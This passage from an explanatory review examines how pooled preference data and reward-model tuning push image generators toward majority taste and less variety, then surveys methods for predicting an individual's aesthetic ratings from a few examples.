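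This complicates the usual remedy for a narrow pool of raters, which is to recruit more widely. If a wider pool brings in more people with reversed preferences, the average will be wrong for a larger share of raters, even though it is more representative. With a narrow pool, the average can seem more accurate than it would be for the eventual audience.

Developers also can't assume that some people are contrarians about everything. Hayashi and colleagues' raters judged fashion photos and landscape videos as well as art, and those with more reversed weights in one category didn't tend to have more in the others. This test was weak, though, because Higashi's eight-number model predicted the fashion and landscape ratings less well than each item's average rating did. Two people who agreed about art were more likely to agree about fashion and landscapes.

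### Profiles that don't reveal age or sex

Higashi also checked what information the four-number profiles contained. In LAPIS, the profiles accounted for more than 80% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract art to figurative art, but only 2% of the variation in their stated interest in art and none of the variation in age. Higashi could correctly predict a person's gender from the profiles 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Results for three face datasets were similar. In the London Set, Higashi used the profiles to predict which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, each rater belonged to, and was right 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

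Higashi did not run this test on photographs. In EVA, older people tended to have more reversed weights, but the correlation was 0.22, so age would account for only about 5% of the differences. Experience with photography made no difference. But Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Higashi cites, found that education and experience with art and photography helped explain why people disagree more about artworks than about photos.

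Demographics could also matter more between samples than within them. Higashi reports no test of nationality for LAPIS, and culture is one possible reason the European raters differed from the Japanese and Chinese ones. Within a sample, though, age and sex are weak predictors of what a person likes. A developer who wants to serve several audiences would probably do better to group people by their ratings, although there is no natural place to divide a single hump.

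## Image generators tuned to one preference score

Developers who tune image generators usually pool many people's choices between pairs of pictures, seldom grouping the people by taste. They train one reward model on those choices and tune the generator to score well on it. Pooling can let the majority's taste determine the score, and tuning can make the pictures more alike even when everyone agrees about which ones look good.

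### From choices to a score

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app that generates pictures. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. The training data contain 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users, whom the researchers found through social media.

With these choices they trained PickScore, a version of CLIP that scores a picture together with its prompt. For each pair, training tries to reduce

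loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected picture − score of chosen picture))

This training rule is based on the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.69 if the two pictures have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen picture scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. A tie counts as half a vote for each picture.

If 60% of people choose one picture over another, the loss is smallest when the first picture's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If 95% choose it, the best difference is 2.94. The difference therefore depends on how many people prefer a picture, not on how strongly they prefer it. A picture can score far higher than another because everyone likes it slightly more, but the two get the same score if half the voters love the first and the other half find it slightly worse.

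On 500 test pairs, PickScore's accuracy was 70.5%, with half marks for some ties. Random guessing and the LAION predictor both got 56.8%. The researchers' friends and colleagues got 68.0%, but Kirstain et al. point out that these people didn't know what the original users had wanted to make.

Unlike AVA, Pick-a-Pic records who made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those records to model 631 of the most active users separately. PickScore's developers could have used the user records too, but they chose to pool everyone's choices.

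### Why pairwise votes favour the majority

In the earlier example, group A rates the street photo 9, the sunset 7 and the misty landscape 3, while group B rates them 3, 7 and 9. Suppose A makes up 60% of the raters and everyone votes for the picture they rated higher in each pair. The street photo beats both other pictures by 60% to 40%, and the sunset beats the landscape by the same margin.

| | Street photo | Clean sunset | Misty landscape |
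|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.6 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Bradley–Terry score (sunset set to 0) | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

The sunset has the highest mean rating, but the street photo has the highest Bradley–Terry score. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the general rule that, under this model, whichever option people prefer more than half the time must have the higher score. The street photo therefore has the highest score once A's share passes one half, whereas with mean ratings it needed two thirds, and the compromise never has the highest score on its own.

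If the street photo replaces the sunset, each member of A gains two points and each member of B loses four, but each person has only one vote.

Real voters are less consistent, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own marks as the scores. Members of A would then choose the street photo over the sunset 88% of the time, and members of B only 2% of the time. The street photo would need the support of about 58% of raters to rank first. With even noisier votes, that share would approach two thirds. Pairwise data therefore tend towards majority rule, but how strongly depends on how often people vote against their own preferences when they score two pictures similarly.

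### How tuning narrows the output

The usual aim of preference tuning, as *FestDPO* (2026) sets it out, is to raise the average score of the generator's pictures while subtracting a penalty for departing from the original generator. The penalty is a number *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two generators' outputs differ. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. For a given prompt,

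tuned share of a picture = original share × exp(score / *b*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. A smaller *b* means harder tuning. With the three photos' mean ratings for equal groups, and equal shares to begin with, the results are as follows.

| | Street photo | Misty landscape | Clean sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Original share | 33% | 33% | 33% |
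| Share at *b* = 1 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Share at *b* = 0.25 | 2% | 2% | 96% |

The calculation would be the same if every rater had given exactly these marks. The score would then match everyone's marks, yet a user who asked for ten pictures at *b* = 0.25 would usually get nine or ten sunsets. The score is calculated for one picture at a time, so it cannot reflect a preference for the second picture to differ from the first.

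A personal score would not prevent this either. For a member of A, with marks of 9, 3 and 7, the street photo's share would be 88% at *b* = 1 and almost 100% at *b* = 0.25. The output is less varied than with the shared score because one person's marks are further apart than the averages. Personalisation changes which picture dominates, but variety has to be handled separately.

The formula also shows how tuning can enlarge a majority. If 60% of people prefer one picture to another, and the reward model learns this correctly, tuning at *b* = 1 produces the two pictures in the ratio 60 to 40. At *b* = 0.25 the ratio is about 84 to 16.

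Without any penalty, the top picture eventually takes everything. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe this with an equation from the study of evolution, in which each kind of picture grows at a rate equal to its score minus the current average:

rate of change of share = share × (score − average score)

A kind that scores slightly below the best shrinks more slowly than one that scores far below it, but it still disappears.

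Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular family of tuning methods, amplifies small differences even more. It generates a group of pictures for a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 6, 6 and 7 become about −0.7, −0.7 and 1.4. Scores of 6, 6 and 6.01 become the same three numbers, so the method pushes just as hard towards a picture that scores only 0.01 higher than the others.

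### Measuring the lost variety

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the LAION aesthetic score. Three existing methods raised the average score from 5.40 to between 6.78 and 7.22. The pictures also became more alike, as a measure of their visual diversity fell from 0.65 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Their scores from ImageReward, a reward model that also considers the prompt, fell from 0.90 to 0.51 or less.

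Some of this loss comes from the training method. The formula leaves a share for every kind of picture, but training can settle on one high-scoring kind and lose the rest. Lee and colleagues instead alternate between searching for varied high-scoring pictures and training the generator to reproduce everything the search finds. Their method reached a score of 8.04 with a diversity of 0.53, better than the three existing methods on both. A version with an added penalty for moving away from the original generator scored only 6.99 but kept diversity at 0.58. Another method searches for high-scoring pictures during generation and doesn't retrain the generator. It reached 7.22 with no measurable loss of diversity, but the search takes extra computing time for every picture.

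In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuned generators could still vary their pictures on request. They wrote 3,200 prompts asking for particular kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. The table shows results for the generator FLUX.1 Dev and for four versions tuned with the reward model HPSv2.1. In the four variety columns, higher numbers mean more variety, except for faces, where lower numbers do.

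| Version | HPSv2.1 score | Faces (similarity) | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (their method) | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The Flow-GRPO version got the highest HPSv2.1 score but lost three quarters of its range of styles. The prompts named the styles, so the model failed to follow them, which is more serious than producing a narrow range of styles when the prompt doesn't name one.

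Errors in the score account for some of this. A separate aesthetic predictor gave the Flow-GRPO version's pictures an average of 5.89, compared with 6.42 for FLUX.1 Dev's. HPSv2.1 tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, and Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture. D²-Align builds on this observation by learning a fixed change to the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt, then tuning the generator with the altered score.

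D²-Align gave more variety than FLUX.1 Dev on all four measures, though only slightly more for tones. But it raised the HPSv2.1 score less than Flow-GRPO did, and SRPO lowered it. Part of the advantage of D²-Align and SRPO may therefore come from pushing the generator less hard towards the original score. Comparing every method at the same HPSv2.1 score would help to settle this.

*DiverseGRPO* compares generators at similar quality. Its method sorts the pictures for each prompt into clusters that look alike, then gives each picture a bonus proportional to √(number of pictures / size of its cluster). If 15 of 16 pictures show an elephant from the front and one shows it from the side, the square root is about 1.03 for each front view and 4 for the side view. The method also keeps the generator closer to the original during the early steps of generation, which settle a picture's overall composition.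 According to Liu and colleagues, the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity.

The average difference between pictures for the same prompt rose by 14% to 19%, and the quality scores rose slightly, compared with a generator that the researchers had tuned without any penalty. They had left out the penalty because it slows improvement in the score. The comparison doesn't show how much of the original generator's variety came back, or how much an ordinary penalty would have preserved.

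Research on this kind of tuning is growing quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers. One method in their survey, DRIFT, increased diversity by 9% to 43% at the same level of agreement with the reward model. Another, DisCo, penalises similar faces in pictures of several people, which raised the share of distinct faces from under 50% to 98.6%.

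Bonuses of this kind reward variety of any sort. In the three-photo example, they could bring back the street photo and the landscape, which would please both groups, but they could equally favour an unusual camera angle that nobody cares about. To find out whether the extra variety serves different tastes, researchers would have to ask people with different tastes to choose from the results.

### Sameness without preference tuning

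Filtering the training images can also reduce a generator's variety by removing unusual pictures before any tuning begins. A 2024 study by Astolfi and colleagues, which *DiverseGRPO* cites, found that newer generators such as LDM-Turbo followed prompts more closely than older ones and made more realistic but less diverse images.

Another possible cause is guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow the prompt more strongly. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred pictures made at a guidance setting of 9 to those made at 3. The stronger guidance also worsened the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure that compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. This measure reflects both realism and variety, so the result doesn't show which of them suffered. Developers can therefore move a generator towards popular pictures just by changing a setting.

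FLUX.1 Dev had a narrower range of styles than two of its tuned versions. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the developers had probably tuned it for aesthetics before releasing it, so its narrow range may not show that generators produce similar pictures without preference tuning. The evidence that they do is therefore much weaker than the evidence that tuning reduces variety.

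### Asking for unconventional pictures

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo and colleagues argue that tuning to a universal preference stops image generators from making unconventional pictures even when users ask for them.

To test this, they took 300 ordinary captions and used the language model Qwen3-VL to add requests for qualities that reward models usually penalise, such as blur, clashing colours, oppressive darkness or melted shapes. They took these qualities from the descriptions of bad pictures in an existing preference dataset's instructions. For each caption, each generator made one picture from the ordinary version and one from the unconventional prompt. The reward models scored both pictures against the unconventional prompt.

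Qwen3-VL also supplied the reference answers by judging which picture fitted that prompt better. The researchers left out ties. People's judgments agreed well with Qwen3-VL's, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how often each scoring model gave the higher score to the picture in the reference answer. The middle column follows a dataset comparison in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

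| Scoring model | Main source of preferences | Fitting picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 97% |
| CLIP | None | 91% |
| PickScore | Users of image generators | 85% |
| HPS | Users of image generators | 84% |
| ImageReward | Recruited annotators | 76% |
| MPS | Recruited annotators | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Recruited annotators | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Recruited annotators | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP measure how well a text fits a picture and have had no preference training. Their success suggests that the prompts weren't too hard to understand. Their task was also easier, because they don't rate beauty, so beauty can't outweigh the prompt in their scores. HPSv3 builds on a different model, Qwen2-VL, so testing Qwen2-VL before preference training would show more directly what the training changed.

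Guo and colleagues also report a second accuracy measure, F1. Taken together, most of the figures imply that the reference answer was the unconventional picture in about nine out of ten pairs, so a program that always chose the unconventional picture would have beaten PickScore. The test mostly measures whether a model will score the unconventional picture higher when the prompt asks for it, and much less whether the model can recognise a failed attempt. HPSv3's 38% is poor whichever of these abilities the test measures.

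The models trained on users' own choices did better than all four trained mainly on annotators' choices. This may be because users care more than annotators do about getting what they asked for, which would also fit the PickScore researchers' explanation of why their friends did worse than the model. But this is only a promising idea, because there are just six reward models and they differ in many other ways.

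### How HPSv3 handles disagreement

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 to cover a wide range of picture quality, from poor generated pictures to excellent photographs. First, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures. To become an annotator, a person had to match the resulting answers on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and the researchers kept a pair for training only if its confidence score was at least 0.95.

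In the three-photo example with a 60 to 40 split, all three pairs would probably fail this test. HPSv3's scores for the three photos would then depend on how it extrapolates from pairs that people agree about, and it would learn neither the majority's favourite nor the compromise. If nearly everyone prefers a sharp picture to a blurred one for ordinary prompts, the model may apply that preference even when a prompt asks for blur. This could explain much of its result in Guo and colleagues' test, although nobody has checked by training HPSv3 with the contested pairs put back.

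About 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and choices by Midjourney users, and did not go through the 95% confidence filter. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the filtering when they write that only pairs above the threshold entered training. A confidence of 0.95 also does not mean that 95% of annotators agreed. In one example from Ma and colleagues, eight of nine agreed and the confidence was 0.98.

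The instructions also matter, because they told annotators to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge only by how well the picture matched the text. A model that accurately predicted the annotators' choices would sometimes rank an attractive picture above one that fits the prompt. Averaging over a broader group of people could produce the same fault if they followed the same instructions.

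The annotators were probably a narrow group as well. About 89% were aged 18 to 40, and Ma and colleagues did not collect information about ethnicity or cultural background. They acknowledge that annotators often disagreed about ambiguous or subjective pictures, and that the dataset is less reliable for those pictures.

HPSv3 has advantages for ordinary use. It predicted 76.9% of the choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore. When Ma and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several reward models, tuning with HPSv2 often added pointless accessories and spots of light to the images, and tuning with HPSv3 did so much less. A reward model can be good at predicting what people usually like and still be unreliable for unusual requests.

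### Tuned generators and their base models

Guo and colleagues also tested ten generators. The next table shows how HPSv3 scored their pictures against the ordinary captions, as a measure of conventional appeal. If a generator carries out the unconventional request, the resulting picture should score low, well below the generator's ordinary picture.

| Generator | Score of unconventional picture | Drop from ordinary picture |
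|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1 Dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (tuned for aesthetics) | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned with PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its pictures when given an unconventional prompt. In about 64% of cases, according to Qwen3-VL, the picture it made from that prompt matched the prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Playground's pictures stayed more conventional than Stable Diffusion XL's, but only because they started from a higher score. The scores of both models dropped by about the same amount.

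The version tuned with PickScore gave more mixed results. It made prettier pictures than the base model, but Guo and colleagues found no significant drop in how often those pictures fitted the unconventional prompt better than the ordinary picture did.

Nano Banana, Google's commercial generator, made the largest change. According to Guo and colleagues, it and OpenAI's GPT-Image handle both conventional and unconventional prompts well. FLUX.1 Krea did best among the FLUX versions, although it was also preference-tuned, towards one company's taste and from a different starting model. So a preference-tuned model can still follow unusual prompts, at least when developers use a different target or don't tune too hard.

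### Angry faces, blurred photographs and paintings

In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces with Nano Banana, then used it to make the same faces angry, fearful or sad. They gave each scoring model a prompt asking for the negative emotion and recorded how often the matching face scored higher than the happy one.

| | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
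| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. BLIP's results suggest that the edited faces showed the right emotions. But every negative face was an edited copy of a happy one, and editing may have left small flaws that lowered the negative face's score. Starting with angry faces and making them happy would control for this.

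Generators showed a similar tendency. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for an emotion, then used BLIP to score how well each generated face showed that emotion. FLUX.1 Dev scored about 0.5 for every emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. Nano Banana scored 0.84 for anger, so a generator could show anger from these prompts.

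The next test used real photographs from AVA. Language models selected 2,928 deliberately unconventional ones, such as photos with motion blur or film grain, and wrote two descriptions of each, a full one that included the unusual style and a plain one that left it out. A generator made a clean picture from the plain description, and HPSv3 scored both the picture and the photograph against the full description. The clean pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average, even though the generator received only the plain description. The gap was largest, at 13.2 points, for photos that imitate worn or faulty film.

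By the basic Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.90 means more than 99% of people would choose the clean picture, which seems unlikely for photos their makers designed to look this way. Some of the gap may come from other differences, since many AVA photos are old web images and the competing pictures were newly generated by computer. Comparing conventional AVA photos with generated versions would show how much of the gap comes from these differences. Researchers could also use AVA's votes to check whether photographers disliked, loved or disagreed about these pictures.

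HPSv3 also gave paintings low scores. About 10,000 works from LAPIS averaged 5.86, below the averages of most generators on the HPSv3 leaderboard. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated pictures typically score 10 to 15. These scores show that HPSv3 measures something other than a painting's reputation, but people who want a picture for their wall might not choose *The Scream* either. The LAPIS raters' scores would be a better standard for judging HPSv3 than the paintings' fame.

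*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (2026), a poster by the same researchers, adds prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. DanceFlux's pictures were polished but lost much of the criticism in the prompts, while FLUX.1 Krea's kept it. HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux picture higher in all 20 pairs for which the poster gives a count.

### User autonomy and the popular default

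Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow average preferences when the user hasn't asked for anything else, but they object when those preferences override an explicit request. They argue that a generator is a creative tool like Photoshop and should carry out its user's intentions, even if few other people share them. Much of what the tuned models suppress is sad, critical or abstract, and Guo and colleagues see no safety reason for suppressing it.

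Guo and colleagues also fear "reversed alignment", in which image generators shape people's preferences. Users who ask for decay and repeatedly get glossy pictures may come to think that gloss is correct. If glossy pictures then fill social media, they may shape the taste of the people who supply the next set of preference data. Guo and colleagues connect this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number replaces the richer value it was supposed to measure.

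Developers could defend a default that most people like, since they have to choose one and many users may regard blur and muddy colours as mistakes. Guo and colleagues respond that only one of the qualities they tested, lack of clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often use it on purpose. They add that better support for unusual requests need not make ordinary pictures worse, and give Nano Banana and GPT-Image as examples.

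The stronger argument is for following explicit requests, because a default is useful only for filling in what the user left out. Commercial generators show that one product can both apply a default and follow requests that depart from it, but not how much money or how large a model this requires. It would still help to know how often people ask for such pictures. Guo and colleagues built their prompts from descriptions of bad pictures, which is a good way to find failures but gives little evidence of how common they are in normal use.

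The reply is much stronger when a prompt leaves the style open, but it depends on what "most people like" means. If 60% of raters prefer the street photo and 40% prefer the sunset, pairwise votes make the street photo the default, although the sunset has the higher mean rating. If the annotators are a narrow group, the default may not suit most users.

A single default is also less necessary than the reply implies. Midjourney, for example, returns four pictures per prompt. The four could include both groups' favourites as well as the sunset, but a developer who scores each picture separately by its mean rating will prefer four sunsets.

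The claim about reversed alignment is harder to assess because the experiments tested models, not users. Testing it would require tracking people's prompts and preferences over months, ideally with some people using a heavily tuned generator and others a lightly tuned one. Users can also switch to another generator, as long as the alternatives aren't all tuned to the same taste.

Guo and colleagues want developers to let users control how strongly the general preference applies, recruit more varied annotators and be open about what they optimise. The control would help most directly when users make explicit requests. More varied annotators would change whose preferences the average represents, but if developers kept discarding pairs that annotators disagreed on, they would leave much of the new disagreement out of the training data.

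## Predicting one person's taste from a few ratings

A personalised model has to learn from the kind of disagreement that HPSv3 filtered out. It also has to learn from a small number of ratings, because few people will rate hundreds of photos before using an app. Ten ratings, or even a hundred, are too few for a model to learn from scratch what makes a photo look good, so most methods start from other people's ratings and use the new person's to correct the prediction.

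### Adding a personal offset

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2017) studied individual taste in *Personalized Image Aesthetics* by paying 210 crowd workers to rate 40,000 Flickr photos from 1 to 5, with five workers per photo. Their dataset, FLICKR-AES, records who gave each rating. They calculated each rating's offset, which is the rating minus the photo's average rating.

The offsets followed patterns in content and style. One worker rated landscapes higher than other people did and crowds lower. Another favoured symmetry and gave lower marks to photos of people. Ren and colleagues compared 111 workers with two simulated raters whose offsets were pure noise. The offsets of all 111 correlated more strongly with the photos' properties than the simulated raters' did. However, workers who had rated fewer photos could more easily beat the simulated raters by chance. The simulated raters had 1,000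 photos each, but some workers had rated only 172, which makes chance correlations about 2.4 times as large. The average worker had rated 1,550, so the finding probably holds for most of them.

This suggested a simple method:

predicted rating = generic score + predicted offset

A neural network trained on the average ratings supplies the generic score. A much smaller model predicts how far the person's rating will differ from that score, using 20 numbers, ten for style (such as lighting and symmetry) and ten for content. It can learn from a few ratings because it has so little to estimate. The method also chooses which photos the person rates next, favouring photos unlike those already rated, and especially unlike those for which the generic score was about right.

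Ren and colleagues found that their method predicted ratings better than an existing method that looks for people with similar tastes. But when Goree and colleagues tried an early personalised model on new people, it improved predictions for some and worsened them for others.

*Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced PARA, a larger dataset that researchers now mostly use for testing. It has 31,220 photos, 438 raters and about 25 ratings per photo. The raters also judged each photo's composition, light and colour, said whether they liked its content, and answered questions about their personality and experience with art. All had at least six months' experience labelling data, so their judgements may be more alike than those of the general public.

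### How Undertone describes a photo

*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, September 2026) personalises scores without training a neural network. It uses six publicly available vision-language models, unchanged, and asks each to rate a photo from 1 to 10. It then uses the probability the model assigned to every possible mark before writing a number. If a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the expected score is 7.4, while the written answer would be 7.

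These expected scores are already a good generic model. Their average across the six models correlates at 0.835 with PARA's mean ratings, compared with 0.620 for the LAION predictor. Some of the six may have been trained on PARA, but leaving out the one with the clearest sign of this raised the correlation slightly, to 0.845.

A single score gives little information about what kind of photo it is, so Undertone also records each model's internal numbers just before it answers. Jadhav and colleagues compress these, together with the output of CLIP and two similar models, into 390 numbers per photo. In a variant without CLIP and the other two, predictions from the expected scores alone had a correlation of 0.625 with a person's ratings after 100 examples, and adding the internal numbers raised it to 0.666.

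Undertone predicts a rating as a weighted sum of the 390 numbers plus a constant. Each person has their own weights and constant, so ten ratings cannot determine all 391 values without further information.

### Learning how people differ

Jadhav and colleagues get the further information from 219 other people in PARA, first estimating a separate set of weights for each person. They then use these weights to calculate a *prior*, which describes the weights a new person is likely to have. The prior consists of the average weights, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much each weight varies between people and which weights vary together. They also estimate σ², the variance of people's ratings around the predictions from their own weights.

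When a new person rates some photos, Undertone combines the prior with those ratings:

*w* = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX / σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy / σ²)

Here *w* is the estimate of the person's weights, X holds the numbers describing the photos they rated, one photo per row, and y holds their ratings. The ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing. The first bracket measures the total information in the prior and the ratings. The second adds the weights implied by the prior to those implied by the ratings, each scaled by how much information its source provides.

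With only one number per photo, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average. Suppose the number is 1 for a landscape and −1 for a close-up. Someone with a weight of 1 marks landscapes a point above their usual mark and close-ups a point below it. The crowd's average weight is 1, people's weights vary around it with a variance of 1, and σ² is 4. A new person prefers close-ups, and their ratings taken alone point to a weight of −1. After *n* ratings the estimate is

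*w* = (4 × 1 + *n* × (−1)) / (4 + *n*)

The crowd's view carries as much weight as four of the person's own ratings. This weight is σ² divided by the variance between people. If people hardly differed on this preference, with a variance of only 0.04, it would be 100 ratings.

| Ratings from the person | Estimate if people vary a lot (variance 1) | Estimate if people hardly vary (variance 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
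| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.92 | 0 |

If people's tastes vary a lot, the model correctly predicts a preference for close-ups from the fifth rating on, but if they hardly vary, it still predicts a strong preference for landscapes after ten ratings. Continuing to predict the common preference usually helps in the second case, because ten unusual ratings are more likely to be due to chance than to a taste that almost nobody has.

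When each photo is described by many numbers, the prior can also help predict one preference from another. If people who like close-ups also tend to like muted colours, a high mark for a brightly coloured close-up will raise the predictions for muted photos. Jadhav and colleagues compared this prior with a simpler one that treats all preferences as unrelated and equally variable, which is equivalent to a linear version of Ren and colleagues' method. With 100 ratings, the full prior improved the correlation by 0.021.

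### How much comes from the person

Jadhav and colleagues used a test that Ryu and Yanaka designed for *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026). A model gets 10 or 100 ratings from each of 200 PARA raters and has to rank 50 other photos as that person would. A second group consists of the 50 raters who agree least with the crowd. Jadhav and colleagues also tested the method on the *LAPIS* artworks, which Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose with the help of art historians. For that test, the prior came from other LAPIS raters. The table shows average rank correlations.

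| | Photos, 10 ratings | Photos, 100 | Least typical raters, 10 | Least typical raters, 100 | Artworks, 10 | Artworks, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's ratings without the prior | 0.325 | 0.606 | 0.246 | 0.464 | 0.265 | 0.554 |
| Prior without the person's ratings | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Both (Undertone) | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.473 | 0.524 | 0.532 | 0.627 |

For photos, nearly all the accuracy comes from the prior, which predicts the crowd's taste before the person has rated anything. Ten ratings from the person raise the correlation by 0.008, and 100 raise it by 0.037. The gain from 100 ratings is small but does reflect personal taste, since replacing them with a random other rater's lowers the correlation by 0.051. Using a simpler method, Ryu and Yanaka similarly found that a model fitted to PARA's average ratings predicted individuals about as well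 as one fitted to 100 of each person's own ratings.

For artworks, the person's ratings add 0.111 and 0.206. People disagree more about art, so the crowd's view is a worse starting point and leaves more for personal ratings to correct. A developer might reasonably use a generic model to sort holiday photos and a personalised one to recommend paintings.

Many more ratings bring only modest further gains. For 140 PARA raters who had each supplied 1,000 ratings for training, going from 100 to 500 ratings added 0.017, and going from 500 to 1,000 added 0.006. With all 1,000, using the prior added only 0.008 over using the person's ratings alone.

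Older networks still do better under PARA's original test, which uses different raters. With 100 ratings, the best of them scores 0.739, compared with 0.678 for Undertone. Their advantage comes at least partly from predicting the crowd better. Yang and colleagues' network scored 0.681 before it had any of a person's ratings. Ten ratings raised that score by 0.0003, and 100 raised it by 0.014. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, since the network that scored 0.739 reached only 0.620 when Ryu and Yanaka trained it for their own test. After training on PARA's photos, the same network scored only 0.206 on artworks.

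Undertone also loses accuracy when the prior comes from a different kind of picture, but less severely. With a prior from PARA's photos, it reached 0.430 on artworks after ten ratings and 0.573 after 100. That is still better than using the person's ratings alone.

### Asking people what they like

Ratings don't show why someone likes a photo, so Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) added an interview in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. Thirty people each rated 300 PARA photos from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then answered 35 questions in a text chat with a language model. The questions covered subjects and stories they liked, pictures that had given them goosebumps, and their tastes outside photography. A second model took notes and suggested what to ask next.

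To turn the interviews into features, Abe and colleagues first fitted a simple model to some of the person's ratings and found the photos where its predictions were furthest off. They gave these photos and the interview notes to a language model, which described qualities that might explain the errors. Another model then scored how well each description fitted each photo, from 0 to 4. The researchers dropped descriptions that fitted few photos or had little relation to the person's ratings, and combined the rest with the prediction of a neural network they had tuned to the same person.

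This reduced the average error on 45 unseen photos from 0.561 points for the network alone to 0.549, an improvement of about 2%. Without the interviews, the error was 0.552, so they account for only 0.003 of a point. Abe and colleagues call the interviews crucial because only the version that used them was significantly better than the network, but a direct comparison of the two versions would be a better test. The complete system helped most with photos that people gave a 5, where it reduced the error by 21% on average, although there were only 59 such ratings.

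The participants also tried to predict each other's ratings. Each predictor studied another person's ratings of 255 photos and a summary of that person's interview, then guessed the ratings for the remaining 45. On average, people did worse than every AI model in the comparison. The full system beat the best of five human predictors for 22 of the 30 participants. The network alone also beat the best human predictor for 22, so this result doesn't depend on the interviews.

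Abe and colleagues report that people's wrong guesses leaned towards their own taste, but their measure would show this even without such a bias. They correlated (guess − actual rating) with (guesser's own rating − actual rating). Both differences subtract the actual rating, so both tend to be high when it is unusually low. Someone who guessed the crowd's average every time would usually seem biased towards their own taste too.

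Participants rated the 45 photos again at least two weeks later. These second ratings were further from the first than the system's predictions were, which leads Abe and colleagues to suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than their future self. A simpler explanation is that both of a person's ratings contain random error. If the error in each rating has a variance of 1, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of 2, while the difference between the first rating and a perfect estimate of the person's lasting taste has a variance of only 1. A model can therefore be closer to the first ratings than the second ratings are, while still making many mistakes about the person's taste.

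The study also counts strictness as part of personalisation, because it measures the gap between predicted and actual marks instead of comparing their order. If a model learned only that someone marks half a point low, its predictions would improve without it learning which photos they prefer. The sample was narrow as well. All 30 participants were in their twenties, 25 were men, and the interviews were in Japanese.

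### From art to fashion and landscapes

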